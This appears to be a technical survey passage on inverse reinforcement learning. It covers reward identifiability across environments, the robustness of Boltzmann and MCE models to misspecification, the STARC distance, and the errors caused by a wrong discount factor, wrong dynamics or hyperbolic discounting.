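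In Example A, a second discount factor helps distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one. The shaped function gave 1 for the direct route, and −1.8 and then 3 for the two steps of the detour. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 under both functions. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.99 under the original and −1.8 + 0.99 × 3 = 1.17 under the shaped one. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would then take the direct route 50% of the time under the original function and 46% under the shaped one. An experimenter can't easily change how patient someone is, but discounting can also represent the risk that the process ends after each step, which an experimenter can change.

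In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues (2022) study several experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics and discount factors. They ask whether the data identify the reward and whether the learned reward generalises to a new environment.

This approach requires the person to want the same things in every environment and the reward not to depend on the next state. If the reward does depend on the next state, and an action can lead to k different states, each environment reveals at most one average of the k rewards. Identifying all k, even up to shaping, would take at least k environments with different transition probabilities.

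### Assuming more about the reward

Without more data, the learner can choose among the remaining reward functions by making further assumptions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that change over time, which are more ambiguous because the data leave one number undetermined for every state at every time step. One of their methods assumes that the reward rarely changes and finds the reward function with the fewest changes. The other assumes that the reward is always a combination of a few unknown features and looks for a solution with the fewest features.

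They tested the second method in a five-by-five grid where an agent's desire to reach home or water varied over time. The learnt reward produced nearly optimal behaviour in grids with added barriers or "sticky" cells, and the method did better than two earlier ones. But the true reward in this test was a combination of two features, as the method assumes. The first method also needed a lot of data, finding all five changes in the reward from 8 million trajectories but only about one from 200,000.

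Normalisation is a more common choice, and the economists' anchor actions are one form of it. A more general form, from van der Laan and colleagues, fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. This selects the true reward function only if that function satisfies the constraint. In the gamble with γ = 0.9, fixing the reward of the last step at 0 selects the reward function that gives 1 for gambling. If the person actually gets 5.5 for gambling and −10 for leaving the first state, the learner will overvalue the gamble by 0.9 when the odds are 60 to 40. Normalisation is therefore safest when there is outside evidence for the constraint, such as an option that plausibly has no immediate reward, or separate data on measured rewards.

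*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to transfer a normalised reward to an environment with different dynamics and a different discount factor. The method solves the equations for both environments together. This makes the result less sensitive to estimation errors caused by limited data in the first environment, but it cannot correct a normalisation that is wrong about the person.

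### Learning only what transfers

A learner that only has to act well in a known set of environments doesn't need the whole reward function. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each batch of expert demonstrations. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a robotics lab can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

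The learner first cycles through all available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward it is least sure about. Any parts that don't affect behaviour in any of the environments stay unknown, but they make no difference there.

After n rounds, the loss in the worst environment is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments are in the set. This guarantee assumes an MCE policy with known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Under dynamics outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, because behaviour there may depend on something that none of the available environments revealed.

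Sometimes the learner changes the environment by acting on what it has learnt. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and poachers. Suppose rangers patrol a site half of the time. One poacher gets a reward of 1 from going there whether or not the rangers are present. Another gets 11 if they are absent and −9 if they are present. Both get 1 on average, so they visit the site equally often, but only the second would respond to more patrols. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed policy of the leader reveals enough to guarantee a nearly optimal choice, even with unlimited observations. In such a game, the rangers would have to vary their patrols while learning what the poachers want.

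## What if the learner's assumptions about the person are wrong?

The guarantees so far require the learner's behavioural model to be correct. But Orsini and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function.

### What robustness means

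Suppose the learner assumes the behavioural model f, but the data come from a different process g. The learner observes g(R\*) and ends with some reward function R' that fits, meaning that f(R') = g(R\*). To say whether R' is good enough, we first decide which reward functions count as equivalent, for example those with the same optimal policies or those with the same policy order. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if

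f(R1) = g(R2) implies that R1 and R2 are equivalent, for all reward functions R1 and R2.

Skalse and Abate's 2023 definition has two further conditions. First, any data that g can produce must also be possible under f, since otherwise the learner may find no reward function that fits. Second, f must identify the reward up to equivalence when f is correct. This excludes cases where some data would leave f unable to distinguish between non-equivalent rewards, but g never produces that data.

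Their main tool is a lemma about harmless changes, meaning changes that always turn a reward function into an equivalent one. If f is good enough when it is correct, then f is robust to misspecification with g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for some harmless change t.

In other words, the person must behave as the learner would expect of someone with an equivalent reward function. To see that this is sufficient, suppose f(R1) = g(R2) = f(t(R2)). Since f identifies the reward up to equivalence, R1 is equivalent to t(R2), and therefore to R2. To see that it is also necessary, for each R, let t(R) be any reward function that produces the data g(R) under f. Then f(t(R)) = g(R), so t(R) is equivalent to R by robustness.

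By the lemma, we only need to list the harmless changes and work out how each affects the data. If no harmless change affects the data, then f(t(R)) always equals f(R), and f is not robust to any error. So a model can be robust only if its data contain some information that is irrelevant to the intended use.

### How robust are the standard models?

The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. For example, if someone occasionally takes the detour in example A by mistake, a learner that assumes optimality will conclude that both routes are equally good. When the goal is to find the optimal policies, the only harmless changes to the reward are optimality-preserving transformations, and none of them affects which actions an optimal person takes. When the goal is to find the whole policy order, the model is usually too ambiguous even if it is correct.

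The Boltzmann model does much better. Skalse and Abate proved that it identifies the optimal policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if their behaviour is otherwise quite unlike the model. Suppose that example A has a third route with a return of 0.5, and that the person takes the best route 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. They take the direct route 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1 infers that the direct route is better than each of the others by 3.3, when the true gaps are 0.1 and 0.5. It still finds the best route but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good.

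For the learner to get the whole policy order right, the Boltzmann model has to be correct in everything except β. This follows from the lemma, because the changes that preserve the policy order are shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. The first two don't affect a Boltzmann-rational policy, and doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. The true β may even differ between people with different reward functions. Similarly, the MCE model can be wrong only in the weight of the bonus for randomness.

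A learner that confuses these two models can draw the wrong conclusion about the reward, even though both models leave the same rewards indistinguishable. Suppose there are two ways to go from s1 to s2 in example A, each with a reward of 1. The direct route is still better, with a return of 1 versus 0.9 for the detour. But the MCE objective also rewards having a choice at s1, so with β = 1 the MCE policy takes the detour about 63% of the time. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational policy would infer that the detour is better.

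Robustness to errors in the noise level is likely to extend to other models. Skalse and Abate show that a continuous behavioural model, in which small changes in reward cause small changes in policy, must depend on the scale of the rewards unless it predicts the same policy for everyone. If scale had no effect, the policy would stay the same as all rewards shrank towards zero, so it would have to match the policy of someone indifferent to everything. A useful continuous model therefore depends on scale, although scale does not affect the policy order.

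### A wrong discount factor

Errors in the discount factor are more serious. Suppose that the person in example A discounts at 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.95. The true rewards are 1 for the direct route, and 0 and then 1 for the two steps of the detour. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the learner can tell from their choices that the direct route is better by 0.1. If it takes the reward for the direct route to be 1, it needs rewards x and y for the detour such that

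x + 0.95y = 0.9.

Rewards of 4.7 and −4 satisfy this equation, since 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9. They fit the behaviour exactly, and more data would not rule them out. But at the person's actual discount factor, the detour is worth 4.7 − 3.6 = 1.1 under these rewards, so the learnt reward function ranks it first.

Other solutions are less harmful. Rewards of −0.05 and 1 also fit the data, and they make the detour worth 0.85 at the true discount factor, so the direct route still has the higher value. The data give the learner no reason to prefer this solution to the other.

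In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that no model whose policies are unaffected by shaping can guarantee the right optimal policies when the discount factor is wrong, as long as actions affect where the agent goes. A similar result holds for models unaffected by S'-redistribution when the transition dynamics are wrong. Both results cover all three standard models. But they don't distinguish small errors from large ones, and Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to a similar policy order. To test this, they needed a way to measure how wrong a reward function is.

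### Measuring the error

The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying all rewards by 100 gives a list that is far from the original but ranks policies in the same order. A list of tiny rewards is close to its negative, but the negative reverses the order.

The STARC distance removes the irrelevant differences first. It is defined for given dynamics and a given discount factor, and the version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

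1. Among all reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards.
2. Divide it by its length, which is the square root of that sum. (If all its rewards are zero, leave it as it is.)
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly among three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The first step subtracts the mean, giving 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the second step rescales these to 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. A second reward function that swaps the last two rewards becomes 0.53, −0.80 and 0.27 after the same steps. The distance between the two reward functions is 0.76.

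The distance is this large, even though the two reward functions agree on the best option, because someone who trusted the second function would willingly switch from the option worth 0.9 to the one worth 0.5, losing 80% of the difference between the best and the worst. The STARC distance is designed to track this worst-case loss. Up to constant factors, it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the fraction of the range of possible true returns that one can lose by switching to a policy the other reward function ranks at least as high. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. In a large environment, two reward functions picked at random are usually about 0.7 apart, so an error of 0.5 is large.

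With this distance, one can say how much misspecification keeps the error below a chosen limit ε. For the Boltzmann and MCE models and any ε below 0.5, the person must behave as the model predicts for some altered version of their reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that the alteration may include any change that preserves the policy order, plus one further change of length at most

L × sin(2 arcsin ε),

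where L is the length of the reward function after the first step above. For small ε this is about 2εL, so keeping the error within 0.1 allows a further change of about 20% of L. The condition is exact, but it is hard to tell from it whether a particular mistake about people is acceptable.

### Small mistakes, large errors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore studied particular mistakes. They proved that if the discount factor or the transition dynamics are wrong by any amount, no error bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds for all three standard models.

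The 0.5 comes from the ambiguity of the data. In example A, the learner's candidates include one reward function that ranks the routes correctly at the true discount factor and one that reverses the ranking, and the distance between the two is 1. In general, the candidates include pairs whose distance is 1 or as close to 1 as we like. No reward function can be closer than 0.5 to both members of a pair at distance 1, so at least one member is 0.5 or more from the true reward function.

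Skalse and Abate use a grid whose floor may be slippery to illustrate what happens when a learner is wrong about the environment's dynamics. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any move to the right, including diagonal moves, and −1 for any move to the left. A second person gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns both people an average reward of 1, so they behave identically. On a dry floor, the first person wants to go right and the second wants to go left. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is dry will draw the same conclusion about both people, so it must be badly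 wrong about one of them.

Errors in the observed policy can also be harmful, and they are unavoidable in practice because learners estimate the policy from a limited number of observations. Skalse and Abate proved that a model is robust to small errors in the policy exactly when very different reward functions always produce clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition under the STARC distance. For example, if we divide all rewards in example A by 100, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the direct route 50.025% of the time. If we also reverse the signs of the rewards, they take it 49.975% of the time. These two reward functions are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, but an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to make the learner mistake one for the other.

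Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve this problem, because two routes with large rewards can have nearly equal returns. If the second step of the detour has a reward of 1.110, the detour is worth 0.999 and the direct route is slightly better. If that reward is 1.112, the detour is worth 1.0008 and is slightly better. A minimum gap between the returns would help in example A. If the person always preferred one route by at least 0.1, they would take it at least 52.5% of the time, and an error of less than 2.5 percentage points could not reverse the ranking.

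This result is less alarming than the ones about discounting and dynamics, because a person who is almost indifferent between the routes loses almost nothing when the learner picks the wrong one. The STARC distance for the reversal is still the maximum, since it measures losses relative to the range of returns.

### Are these only worst cases?

One could object that the theorems depend on preferences nobody has. Skalse and Abate consider several versions of this objection.

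Skalse and Abate prove that a learner's own biases, such as one against strange reward functions, make no difference when the goal is to find a reward function equivalent to the person's. If two people with different preferences produce the same data, a learner that gives one answer for each set of data must be wrong about one of them. When the goal is only to get close to the person's reward function, a well-chosen bias can help by leading the learner to pick one in the middle of the candidates, but this can at best halve the largest possible error.

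Assuming only that the person's true reward function is an ordinary one does not help either. For any true reward function, some other reward function produces the same data but is very different at another discount factor or under other dynamics. In example A, the learner wrongly inferred rewards of 4.7 and −4 for someone whose true rewards were an ordinary 0 and 1.

The objection is stronger if we restrict both the true reward function and the learner's candidates. Suppose the learner correctly assumes that entering s1 has a reward of 0 and that the direct route has a reward of 1. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.95, it infers a reward of 0.947 for the second step of the detour, which makes the detour worth 0.853 at the true discount factor. This is close to the correct value of 0.9, and the learner correctly ranks the detour below the direct route. It would undervalue every detour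 of this kind by about 5%, so it would reverse the ranking only if the detour were better than the direct route by less than about 6%.

Even a limit on the size of rewards helps when the mistake is small. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.901 instead of 0.9, reversing the ranking requires a reward below −100 for leaving s1, balanced by a reward above 91 for entering it. If the learner knows that all rewards are between −10 and 10, its estimate of the detour's value is off by at most 0.01. At least in this example, arbitrarily small mistakes can cause large errors only if rewards can be arbitrarily large.

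Skalse and Abate accept that some of their negative results may disappear if reward functions are restricted to a smaller set, such as simple ones or those with few nonzero rewards. If the true reward function has a 99% probability of being in the set, and the learner chooses from the set whenever it can, then robustness within the set gives a guarantee that holds with at least 99% probability. But the restriction has to be true of the person, and it can succeed for uninteresting reasons. In Skalse and Abate's example, the reward functions reward only a single kind of step, so a wrong discount factor is harmless because the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

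The harm also depends on how the learnt rewards are used. A learner that uses the rewards of 4.7 and −4 with its own discount factor of 0.95 still chooses the direct route, because the errors in the rewards and the discount factor cancel. In general, a Boltzmann learner that plans with the same wrong discount factor in the same environment still picks the actions the person takes most often. The mistake matters when someone corrects the discount factor, changes the environment or treats the learnt rewards as a description of what the person wants.

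### Better models of people

Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want, because no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of errors. They note that even the discount factor is hard to estimate, since published values for people vary widely. Skalse has little hope for IRL, even with new breakthroughs in AI.

Experiments still give some reason to work on better models. In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, their experiments confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors can shrink as the model improves. This does not contradict the theorems, which concern guarantees for every reward function rather than typical cases.

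One could also try to learn the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that when a learner infers a person's reward function and behavioural model together from the same behaviour, a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out certain degenerate ones. For instance, someone who usually takes the direct route may want to take it and be good at getting what they want, or may want to take the detour and reliably do the opposite of what they want. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, so the learner needs some outside assumption about how people pursue their goals. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learnt the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

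A more realistic model of discounting can also create new ambiguity. The standard models give a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0 and ends the process. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

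Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind buys the membership and then goes home. If a learner assumes optimal behaviour, ordinary discounting and a reward of 0 for going home, it could explain this only by supposing that the person finds buying the membership rewarding in itself. Someone who does foresee the change may not join. The same reward function and hyperbolic discounting can therefore lead to different behaviour, so the learner also needs an assumption about how people deal with their own inconsistency. Only discounting of the form γᵗ avoids such reversals in general.

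Skalse and Abate define three behavioural models for general forms of discounting, and study most of them in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. They show that the behaviour of people who do not discount exponentially generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. Unlike with exponential discounting, even a learner with the right model may therefore be unable to tell what the person should do in the environment that produced the data.
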